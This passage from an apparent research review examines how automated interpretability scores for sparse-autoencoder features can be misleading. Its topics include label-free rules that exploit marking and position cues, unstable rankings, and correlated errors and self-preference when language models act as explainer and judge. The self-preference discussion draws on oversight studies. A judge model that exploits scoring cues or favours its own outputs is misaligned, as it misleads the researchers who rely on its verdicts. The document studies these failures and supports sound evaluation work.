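The counting rule that scores 0.969 has an unfair advantage because someone has to supply the number of marks on the non-activating items. The version that scores 0.905 needs only the unlabelled items of the run. Chen found this version after looking at the data, which tends to inflate a rule's score, but then kept it unchanged and tested it on 500 new features. It scored 0.902 on those, against 0.844 for the judges. On Gemma, its lead is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because the data include only 27 runs covering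 12 features.

The middle-token rule succeeds partly by luck, because the fixed random seed almost never marks the ninth token of a non-activating snippet. With truly random marks, the rule would average 0.880 and beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. It also fails on the Gemma runs, where the peak can be anywhere in the 127-token window.

All these figures depend on marks that Chen reconstructed from the scoring software's public code, because Neuronpedia stores the judges' verdicts but not the marks. When one fixed version of that software was applied to 2,030 stored runs, it produced the same marks as Chen's reconstruction for every item. It also reproduced the order in which Neuronpedia had stored the items, which depends on a seeded shuffle. This is good evidence that the reconstruction is right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia knows exactly which version produced the runs.

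The current version of delphi also has this problem. By default, it no longer centres its 32-token windows, but it always marks the 25th token of a non-activating snippet. Only 4.3% of activating snippets have a mark there, so answering yes whenever the 25th token is unmarked scores 0.978. Centring the windows removes this cue, but Chen then found another rule, based on the remaining marks, that scored 0.994. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, avoids the problem by using detection, which has no marks.

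There is a limit to what any rule of this kind can score. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of whatever the rule reads, such as the number of marks, on activating and non-activating items. Then

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that 80% of activating snippets have one mark and 20% have two, while all non-activating snippets have two. The distance is 0.8, so the best possible score from counting is 0.9. The formula also suggests a repair. If the software copies the mark patterns of activating snippets onto the non-activating ones, the distance is 0 and no rule that reads only marks can beat guessing.

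### Credit for recognising the right excerpt

Simulation scores have a different weakness. The published files of the 2023 OpenAI test sets list each neuron's five strongest excerpts before the random ones. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted a 1 on every token of the first five excerpts and a 0 everywhere else. Chen's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations. GPT-4's predictions from the labels averaged 0.160 and scored lower than Chen's on 287 of the 400 neurons.

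GPT-4 could not have used this shortcut because it never saw the order of the file. The comparison still shows how much of the score can come from separating strong excerpts from random ones, without identifying which token the neuron fires on.

Take two excerpts of four tokens. The neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in the first and all zero in the second. A judge that predicts 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gets a correlation of 0.38, even though it has not picked out the active token. Chen separates the two kinds of success by splitting the correlation:

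$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}\;r_w + \sqrt{B\hat{B}}\;r_b$$

Here $r_w$ measures how well the predictions follow the ups and downs within excerpts, and $r_b$ how well they match the excerpts' averages. $B$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. Predictions that are flat within each excerpt can score at most $\sqrt{B}$, which is 0.38 in the example. $\sqrt{B}$ averaged 0.288 across the 400 neurons, so someone who knew only each excerpt's average activation would have done much better than GPT-4.

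A label can legitimately earn credit for distinguishing between excerpts by describing the passages in which the neuron is active. But labels that are too broad also earn this credit. If a feature fires on "referee", the label "football" will pick out the right excerpts but do little to identify the right token. Reporting $r_w$ next to the total would show when this happens.

### Whether judges take the shortcut

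A judge that consistently followed the marks would have scored far above 0.838, so the stored judges can't have exploited them fully, though they might have done so some of the time. Chen checked this using the few activating snippets whose middle token had no mark. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted these 24 percentage points less often than other activating snippets from the same run. For Llama 3.1 70B, the drop was 3.6 points, which is within the range of chance. If these snippets were simply harder to judge, Llama should have had more trouble with them too. Neither model was less likely to accept activating snippets that had the same number of marks as the non-activating ones.

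A more direct test is to remove the cues and score the labels again. Chen did this by marking the non-activating snippets in patterns taken from the activating ones. The middle-token rule's score fell to 0.494 and the counting rule's to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 in Chen's own run on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001. Chen could not repeat the test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one judge that had given some grounds for suspicion, because Google has retired it. Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead, and it scored slightly better without the cues.

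Another experiment shows how a model can leave a shortcut unused. Chen trained a small network to predict where features fire in the stored snippets. A version trained without labels scored 83% as high as one trained with them, so most of the score was available without labels. Yet the version trained with labels kept only 12% of its score when Chen replaced the label with a blank. It had learned to depend on the labels, although the drop may also reflect that it was never trained on blank labels.

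The shortcuts would be more harmful if they changed how features or dictionaries rank against each other. Chen tested this on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev's simulation scores on the centred snippets had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on windows without a position cue, and a lower one, 0.512, with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token. By a criterion Chen had fixed in advance, these results did not show that the cue reorders features.

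That result is only weakly reassuring, because the test was insensitive. When Chen planted a centre cue in half of 43 features, the criterion missed it in all 200 attempts. The evidence on dictionaries is slightly better. Paulo and colleagues had reported that a dictionary of 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one of 16,000 on the same Gemma model, and removing the mark cues changed that gap by only 0.004. This comparison covers only one pair of dictionaries and uses one judge.

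### Shuffled labels on natural text

Giving a judge the label of a different feature should lower its score sharply if it relies on the label, but only slightly if it relies on the marks or positions. Paulo and colleagues had already run this control on ordinary test items. Chen ran it on test items with the position cue removed.

In one attempt, Chen joined four snippets into a longer passage, but this only moved the peaks to the middle of each snippet. A rule that predicted activity at those four points scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476. Chen then ran GPT-2 small on fresh web text and cut 64-token windows with the peak at a random position. Each feature got five activating windows and five random ones. On these windows, a rule that always predicted activity in the middle scored 0.003.

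On these windows, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Jev did better with the real label for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models were using the labels. A model can still get some credit on these windows for separating activating text from random text, but 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from predictions within windows.

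The shortcut existed, but losing it didn't account for the drop in Jev's score from 0.478 on the centred snippets to 0.331. Chen varied the length and centring of the windows separately. Shortening them from 64 to 17 tokens raised the score by 0.084, while centring them changed it by −0.006.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if the real label beats the best label-free rule on the same items and a shuffled label does not. The stored fuzzing scores for GPT-2 small fail the first condition. The score of 0.838 is a poor guide to how good the labels are, since a method that ignores them can get 0.979. The labels could still be correct, and the matched-mark experiment suggests that at least Llama 3.1 70B was using them.

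### Scores that change when the examples change

A shortcut present in every run pushes scores in the same direction each time. Other parts of the procedure make scores vary, and van der Ben and colleagues measured how much. They used SAEs for two subject models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and four metrics: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the metric then checks whether the feature fires most strongly on the texts that express it clearly.

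The team changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four corpora (two of mixed web text, one of Wikipedia and one of code), five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 strongest examples, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each label. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

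$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance of one feature's score from run to run. If every feature gets the same score each time, and the features differ from one another, the ICC is 1. If the differences between features are all noise, it is 0, and an estimate can come out slightly negative by chance. By the convention the team follows, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia first and Apertus second:

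| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly changes its score, except in fuzzing. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which might have biased the scores towards its own phrasing, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar results for simulation and detection on Pythia. Scores change a great deal when new examples are drawn. One Pythia feature got almost the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The label can't explain that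 range, so it must come from the texts used for the test.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret. A feature that fires mainly on legal prose may rightly get a different score on computer code. But simulation was also unstable between the two collections of web text, where a difference in the kind of text is a less convincing explanation.

### Why the averages look stable

If two features score 0.9 and 0.7 on one draw, and 0.7 and 0.9 on the next, their ranking reverses but their average stays at 0.8. With hundreds of features, the changes in individual scores cancel almost completely in the average.

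On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over the five draws. But the ten best features on one draw had only about one feature in common with the ten best on another, and on Apertus the overlap was no greater than chance. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten stayed the same. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring features for closer study would therefore pick a largely different set with another draw.

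The small size of the test explains much of this. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed verdict moves a feature's score by 0.05, while the standard deviation of scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06. A single verdict can therefore move a feature from the middle of the ranking to near the top. Repeating the test should help. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, the mean of five draws would have an ICC of about 0.52, and the mean of 14 would reach 0.75. Averaging would not help simulation, where the draws showed no lasting differences between features.

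Some of the results may reflect this particular set-up more than the metrics. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. A test on which nearly everything scores close to chance cannot rank features reliably. The simulation prompt printed in the paper also has the model give one number per text, although the metric is meant to compare activations token by token. Averages were generally stable over the five draws, but the simulation average on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52.

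Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE. The type of SAE accounted for at most 15% of the variance they modelled, and for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of metric and subject model. They conclude that pipeline choices matter more than the SAE. The comparison is a little lopsided because it sets the sum of four sources of variation against one, and the estimates are approximate. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different corpora or examples. Averages over many features are safer when one team scores all the SAEs the same way.

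### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability, as they state. Chen's rules are relevant to validity. The middle-token rule always gives the same answers on the same items, so it is perfectly reliable on those items, but its score contains no information about the label.

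Low reliability limits validity because, in standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with any fixed property of the features cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For detection on Pythia with a single draw, that limit is $\sqrt{0.178} \approx 0.42$. Even if detection measured exactly the right thing, one run would give only modest information about which features are easy to describe.

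High reliability does not guarantee that a label is correct. Chen points out that a cue present in every version of a pipeline adds no variance, so a study of variance cannot find it. The same is true of a mistake that the explainer and the judge always share. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting the ICC and the overlap of the top features. That would expose scores that depend on the particular draw, but not a wrong label that both models accept on every draw.

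## Errors that the explainer and the judge share

The chance that both models accept a wrong label depends on the judge's task, and the standard scoring methods give the judge less discretion than its name suggests.

### What the recorded activations rule out

In detection, the judge uses a label to predict which snippets activate the feature, and these predictions are scored against the stored activations, so the judge cannot simply give the label a high rating. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *DECODE*. They used Llama 3.1 70B as one of three explainers and as the only judge, and they expect classification tasks to leave less room for self-preference than open-ended ratings would.

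The formula for balanced accuracy supports them. Suppose a judge accepts a share $t$ of the activating snippets and rejects a share $n$ of the others. Now suppose it favours the label, and so also accepts a share $b$ of all the snippets it would otherwise have rejected. Its score becomes

$$\text{BA}' = \frac{t + b(1-t) + n(1-b)}{2} = \text{BA} - \frac{b\,(t+n-1)}{2}$$

For any judge that does better than chance, $t+n$ is greater than 1, so generosity lowers the score. With $t = 0.8$, $n = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.815. In simulation, adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, because correlation does not depend on the average.

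To raise a score, the judge would have to correctly identify more of the snippets that activate the feature, and that requires information about the feature. This is the best defence of using one model for both jobs, and it rules out favouritism, but not every kind of shared error.

### How a shared bias can still enter

Suppose a feature fires on "hereby", "herein" and "thereof", and the explainer labels it "formal connectives". A judge with similar training may interpret the label as legal adverbs and predict the activations correctly. A person would probably expect the feature to fire on "moreover" and "consequently", and would be wrong. The score then measures how well the label conveys the feature to a similar model, which isn't quite the same as how well it informs a person.

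Some evidence suggests that this is not the usual case. *RouterInterp* (2026) labels how some language models route tokens to different sub-networks. Human raters and a language model applied the same labels to the same examples. Two people gave the same answer 81% of the time, and a person and the model did so 86% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures were 0.49 and 0.60, a difference within the margin of error. The model seems to have applied the labels much as people did, although the study was small. The modest agreement between people also suggests that many of the labels had more than one reasonable reading.

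*C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method for SAEs, reports a closer match. Three people repeated the judge's task on 30 features, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 97.3% of the predictions. The resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74, but each person made 15 predictions per feature, so one different answer could noticeably change a feature's score.

Both models may also overlook the same pattern, such as one that depends on spelling. Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, which makes spelling hard for them, and GPT-3.5 made mistakes with it in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

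Suppose a feature fires on words ending in "-ine". In 70% of its activating snippets the word is a drug or chemical, such as "morphine" or "chlorine", and in the rest it is a word like "engine". The explainer labels the feature "drugs and chemicals". If 2% of the non-activating snippets mention such substances, a judge that applies the label faithfully scores $(0.70 + 0.98)/2 = 0.84$. The mistake does lower the score, because the feature activates on words like "engine" and the judge misses them, but 0.84 is still well above the median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for detection.

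If the judge is bad at spelling and is given the correct label, "words ending in -ine", it might accept 75% of the activating snippets and reject 85% of the others, for a score of 0.80, which is lower than the wrong label's score. This can happen without any favouritism, and even though the labels are tested against real activations, because the weakness that kept the explainer from finding the rule also keeps the judge from applying it reliably. A feature that depends on position, such as one that fires on the opening words of a document, has a similar problem if the snippets don't show where they came from.

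*DECODE* gives a rough idea of how often explainers miss the same thing. It used 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three interpretability researchers inspected some of the features in a visual tool and sorted them by whether the labels were faithful and, if not, what had gone wrong. A separate reference classification covered the 233 features that at least one researcher had given a final category. In 16 of them the labels missed a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix, and in 11 they missed a shared context, such as a topic or tone. So for about 12% of these features, explainers from three companies failed to describe a pattern that was visible in the snippets.

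That figure doesn't apply to the whole dictionary, because the tool steered the researchers towards ambiguous features. The reference classification is also not independent of language models, since one author settled it after consulting labels and reasons written by Claude Opus 4.8. The results give only weak support to the idea that models prefer semantic themes to surface patterns. A strong preference should have made missed surface patterns much more common than missed contexts, but there were 16 missed surface patterns and 11 missed contexts. One of the researchers said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones, so people may have the same weakness.

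Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested a rule that classified features by their scores and similar statistics, without human judgment. The rule classified as well explained 58% of the features labeled noisy in the reference classification, meaning that their snippets had no coherent pattern. Much of this failure probably comes from a lenient threshold rather than the scores themselves, because the rule accepted any feature with an average score of at least 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

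A judge can also guess from context. Activating snippets tend to resemble one another, while random ones don't. If three of the five snippets are about baseball and the label is "competitive activities", the judge can pick out the three without learning much from the label. The small network that Chen trained without any labels shows how much information the snippets contain. But language models given a random feature's label score close to chance, so they don't simply choose the snippets that resemble one another. The label has to be roughly right. Guessing from context therefore raises the scores of vague labels much more than those of completely wrong ones.

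### One reply with both the description and the score

Opinion-based grading has no such protection. For example, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used it in *ScopeSAE* to compare a new kind of SAE with five existing methods. They sampled 100 features per method and sent each feature's top activations to GPT-4o. In a single reply, GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence description, assigned the feature to one of four types and scored it from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a clear pattern with no exceptions, a 4 allowed one or two exceptions, and a 3 meant that quite a few examples didn't fit. The new SAE's features averaged 4.44.

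Nothing in this procedure tests the description. GPT-4o makes no predictions about new text and sees no snippets where the feature is inactive. It also decides what the pattern is before counting the exceptions. Suppose 12 of 15 snippets are about dogs and three about cats. If GPT-4o describes the feature as "dogs", there are three exceptions and the score should be 3. If it writes "pets", there are none and the score can be 5. The scale gives a 2 to a broad theme without structure, which discourages only the vaguest descriptions.

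To check GPT-4o's scores, Zeng and colleagues had people rate 100 features with the same prompt and scale. The human scores were identical to GPT-4o's in 91% of cases, differed by one point in 7% and by two in 2%. Agreement of 91% is far above chance, even when most scores are 4 or 5. For example, if both raters gave a 5 to 60% of features, a 4 to 30% and a 3 to 10%, they would agree by chance on 46%.

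The check against human raters supports the claim that GPT-4o uses the scale as people do, but it is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are right. The raters worked from the same kind of evidence as GPT-4o, so a pattern that holds only for the strongest activations would have misled them too. They also used the categories in the prompt, one of which combines token-level and syntactic patterns with "noise". The published comparison of feature types covers only how often people and GPT-4o chose each type. People classified 42% of features as semantic concepts and GPT-4o classified 38% that way, but these could be different features.

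*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each rate the coherence of a feature's 15 top snippets and propose a label of up to three words, without being told which SAE the feature came from. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. Hiding the source helps when comparing SAEs, because a judge can't favour a design it can't identify. Errors that affect all the designs equally also cancel out in the comparison. But hiding the source doesn't make the two models' judgments independent.

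### How often language models make the same mistakes

The main studies of shared errors among judges used exam questions and choices between two responses, not feature labels. The judges mostly gave their own verdicts with no measurement to correct them, so the results apply more to opinion-based grading than to detection or simulation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

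$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected of two independent models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}} \approx 0.653$. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa \approx 0.42$. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

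Nine judges then marked, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models to the same questions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models resemble capable judges more and also deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama's accuracy was ten percentage points higher.

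The explainer and the judge probably share errors because language models often arrive at the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. When one model's answers were used as the key for marking the others, the accuracy of weaker models was overestimated, especially for those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct.

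The same problem arises with feature labels when researchers choose a judge by its agreement with another model. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how clearly snippets express a feature's label and used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. GPT-4o mini matched 93.4% of the ratings for "not expressed" and 79.3% of those for "clearly expressed", while a compressed Llama 3.3 70B matched 88.7% and 92.6%. They concluded that more capable models evaluate better. That may well be true, but in this comparison a model scores higher if it repeats GPT-4o's mistakes than if it avoids them.

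Models can also rate their own work too highly. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, GPT-5.6-sol was both a contestant and one of three judges. It scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than the other judges' scores would predict, after a correction for how strict each judge was. This was about twice the gap between the top two models. The judges weren't told whose runs they were scoring, but a model could still recognise its own writing style. An explainer that grades its own label in the same reply doesn't need to recognise the style, because the label is already part of its own output.

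Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Each judge saw two responses to a prompt and chose one, and a choice that differed from the reference label counted as an error. The main panel had ten judges, made by giving five openly available models two kinds of prompt each. Their errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.21. The effective number of judges is

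$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which comes to about 3.5 for the ten. This means that their average error rate is as uncertain as that of 3.5 independent judges. It doesn't mean that a panel of three or four would vote equally well.

Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the same data, strong judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the study's three Gemini models, so using different companies did not help much. Pairs of one strong and one weaker judge had a correlation of only 0.07. A weaker judge therefore adds more independent information but makes many more mistakes. The five open models chose correctly only about two thirds of the time.

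The figure of 0.56 may overstate how correlated the strong judges' errors are, because when a reference label is wrong, the judges who answer correctly appear to share an error. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, and judges erred independently on 4% of the pairs, their apparent accuracy would be about 92% and their apparent error correlation about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference labels and found it small, but they tested it only for the ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber any plausible errors in the labels.

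Their ten judges were five models, each used with two prompts. Judges that shared a model had slightly less correlated errors than judges with different models on one dataset (by 0.08), but more correlated errors on another (by 0.19). Switching the judge to a different model may therefore add less independence than one would expect.

Even a judge of a different design may not be independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary language models with Jev, the model in Chen's experiments that returns probabilities instead of text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On rating scales with ordered levels, like the one in *ScopeSAE*, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters. This could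 partly reflect a shared convention about how strictly to rate, since most judges gave lower ratings than people did.

### What a second approval is worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose a label is as likely to be right as wrong, and a model asked to judge it approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. The model's approval has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, which raises the probability that the label is right from 50% to 80%.

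If two such models have errors with correlation $\rho$ and each errs with probability $p$, the likelihood ratio when both approve is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{(1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)}{p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)}$$

With independent errors, this is $0.64/0.04 = 16$. With a correlation of 0.56, both models are right about 73% of the time and both are wrong about 13% of the time, so the ratio is $0.7296/0.1296 \approx 5.6$:

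| Who approves | Error correlation | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 4 | 80% |
| Two models | 0 | 16 | 94% |
| Two models | 0.21 | 9.2 | 90% |
| Two models | 0.56 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Two models | 1 | 4 | 80% |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, a second approval raises the probability that the label is correct by only five percentage points, compared with 14 if the errors were independent. The loss is larger for more accurate models. If each model errs 8% of the time, as the three strong judges did, one approval has a likelihood ratio of 11.5, two independent approvals have a ratio of 132, and two with a correlation of 0.56 have a ratio of about 19.

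The example assumes that the models are equally likely to reject a right label and to accept a wrong one. Approval from a more lenient model is weaker evidence. A model that approves 95% of right labels and 35% of wrong ones also errs 20% of the time overall, but it is only 2.7 times as likely to approve a right label as a wrong one. The calculation applies to opinion-based grading, where an explainer that proposes a label has in effect already approved it. It doesn't apply to detection scores, because the judge then answers questions about snippets, and each answer is checked.

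### Few studies cross explainers with judges

Researchers would need at least two models to test whether judges favour their own labels under activation-based grading. Each model would label the same features and grade both sets of labels. A model can score well on its own labels because it writes good ones. If it favours its own labels, or reads them in a way the other model does not, they would have an advantage that disappears when the other model is the judge.

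Paulo and colleagues come close to this design. In one comparison they kept Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and changed the explainer, and in another they kept the labels, apparently Llama's, and changed the judge. The median scores fill three of the four cells:

| | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's labels, fuzzing / detection | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Claude's labels, fuzzing / detection | 0.75 / 0.75 | not reported |

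Llama scored its own labels 0.01 higher than Claude's on fuzzing and 0.01 lower on detection. When Claude judged Llama's labels, the fuzzing score didn't change and the detection score was 0.02 lower. These differences don't look like favouritism. On simulation, with a smaller sample of 100 features, Llama scored 0.36 with labels written by people and 0.29 with its own. Claude's scores for its own labels are missing, though. If Claude scored them much above 0.75 on fuzzing, that would be a sign of favouritism that wouldn't show up in the other three scores. The scores are also medians, which could hide a small group of features on which an interpretation shared by the explainer and the judge makes a large difference.

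Other studies vary only the explainer or only the judge. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two explainers but used a single judge. *DECODE* used three explainers and a single judge, but its explainers also worked from different inputs, so a higher score for Llama's labels would have several possible explanations. For *C²R*, GPT-5 repeated GPT-5-mini's grading, and their scores had correlations above 0.81, but both models come from OpenAI.

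In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol repeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grading for 250 features without seeing the earlier scores. The two models agreed on whether a feature passed in 87.1% of cases for a score of the feature's effect on output, and in 80.4% for a plausibility rating. In a separate check of the plausibility ratings, two people agreed with the original pass decisions in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. On this evidence, the second model agreed with the first less often than people did, whereas a strong bias shared by language models would produce the opposite result.

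The closest measurement of shared judgment on SAE features comes from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), in which people and five language models worked without labels and tried to spot the snippet that didn't belong among a feature's activating snippets. Across 56 features, the success rates of the four larger models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with people's. Models therefore seem to agree with one another about which features are hard slightly more than they agree with people. Some of the gap is probably noise, since people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100. The correlations also don't measure whether models make the same errors, because two models could find the same features difficult and still choose different wrong snippets.

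## Tidy labels for features with several unrelated meanings

An accurate label for a polysemantic feature would have to mention all of its unrelated meanings, but the usual pipeline tends to produce a label that mentions only one. McCann describes the reverse problem, in which many features share a label. Even when the explainer describes its examples correctly and the judge applies that description correctly, the label can leave a large part of the feature's activity undescribed.

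### How a mixed feature gets a clean label

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 snippets in a corpus. In 700 of them it responds to legal citations such as "347 U.S. 483", and in the other 300 to recipe quantities such as "2 tbsp. butter". Legal citations activate it more strongly, and the 20 snippets with the highest activations all contain legal citations.

An explainer that sees only those 20 will write "legal citations", as would most people. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that researchers usually find polysemantic units by spotting distinct groups among the top activations. One of their examples is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. This method works only if the neuron fires strongly enough for both groups to appear among its top activations.

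Sampling from the whole range of activation, as delphi does, would give the explainer about 28 legal snippets and 12 recipes. But delphi's instructions don't allow a list, so the explainer can ignore the recipes as uninformative or look for a phrase that covers both groups, such as "numerical references". According to Zhang and Wang, EleutherAI found that labels written from uniformly sampled examples were too broad.

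The next step is the detection test. Assume that the judge applies each label literally, that no non-activating snippet contains a legal citation or a recipe quantity, and that 10% of them contain some other number. The balanced accuracies are then:

| Label | Activating snippets from the top | Activating snippets from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal citations" | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| "Numerical references" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
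| "Legal citations and recipe quantities" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the test uses only top activations, the label that misses 30% of the feature's activity gets a perfect score. When the test uses the whole range, the judge accepts 70% of the activating snippets and rejects all the non-activating ones, which gives $(0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85$. The vague label, "numerical references", then scores higher than the partial one, although a reader would expect it to include phone numbers and football results.

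Simulation penalizes a label even less for omitting a weaker meaning, because weak activations contribute little to a correlation. Suppose the feature activates at 10 on 70 tokens in legal citations, at 3 on 30 tokens in recipes, and at 0 on 900 others. A judge that predicts 10 on the legal tokens and 0 everywhere else gets a correlation of 0.98.

### What a pass mark of 0.8 would certify

If a label covers a share $c$ of a feature's activating snippets and fits none of the others, a judge that applies it literally scores

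$$\text{BA} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

A score of 0.8 therefore requires $c$ to be at least 0.6. A researcher who kept every label scoring 0.8 or higher would accept labels that leave out up to 40% of the activity. The F1 score helps with labels that are too broad, but it would not help much here. "Legal citations" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so its F1 score is 0.82.

These figures are for a test that samples the whole range of activation. If the test uses only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, a score of 0.8 is no evidence that the label fits the rest. Suppose the feature fired on 300 legal citations and 700 recipes, with the citations still the strongest. The label "legal citations" would score 1.00 on the top snippets but only 0.65 on the whole range.

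The meaning of the pass mark also depends on the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the snippets that fit a label and 10% of those that don't. A perfect label for a feature with one meaning then scores 0.85, the same score "legal citations" gets from a perfect judge on the mixed feature. With the weaker judge, "legal citations" scores about 0.75 on that feature and fails. A label that covers a fraction $c$ of the activity scores $0.5 + 0.35c$ with this judge, so it must cover 86% to reach 0.8. A better judge would let more partial labels through unless the researcher also raised the pass mark.

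### Neurons that changed meaning with the dataset

The choice of corpus can also determine which of a feature's meanings appears to be the main one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before language models began labelling neurons. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early Google language model. For a sample of neurons in the final layer, they looked at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

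Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to ones about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the neuron, and new sentences from the same dataset would probably have confirmed it.

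The team then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets held top-activating sentences and which held random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

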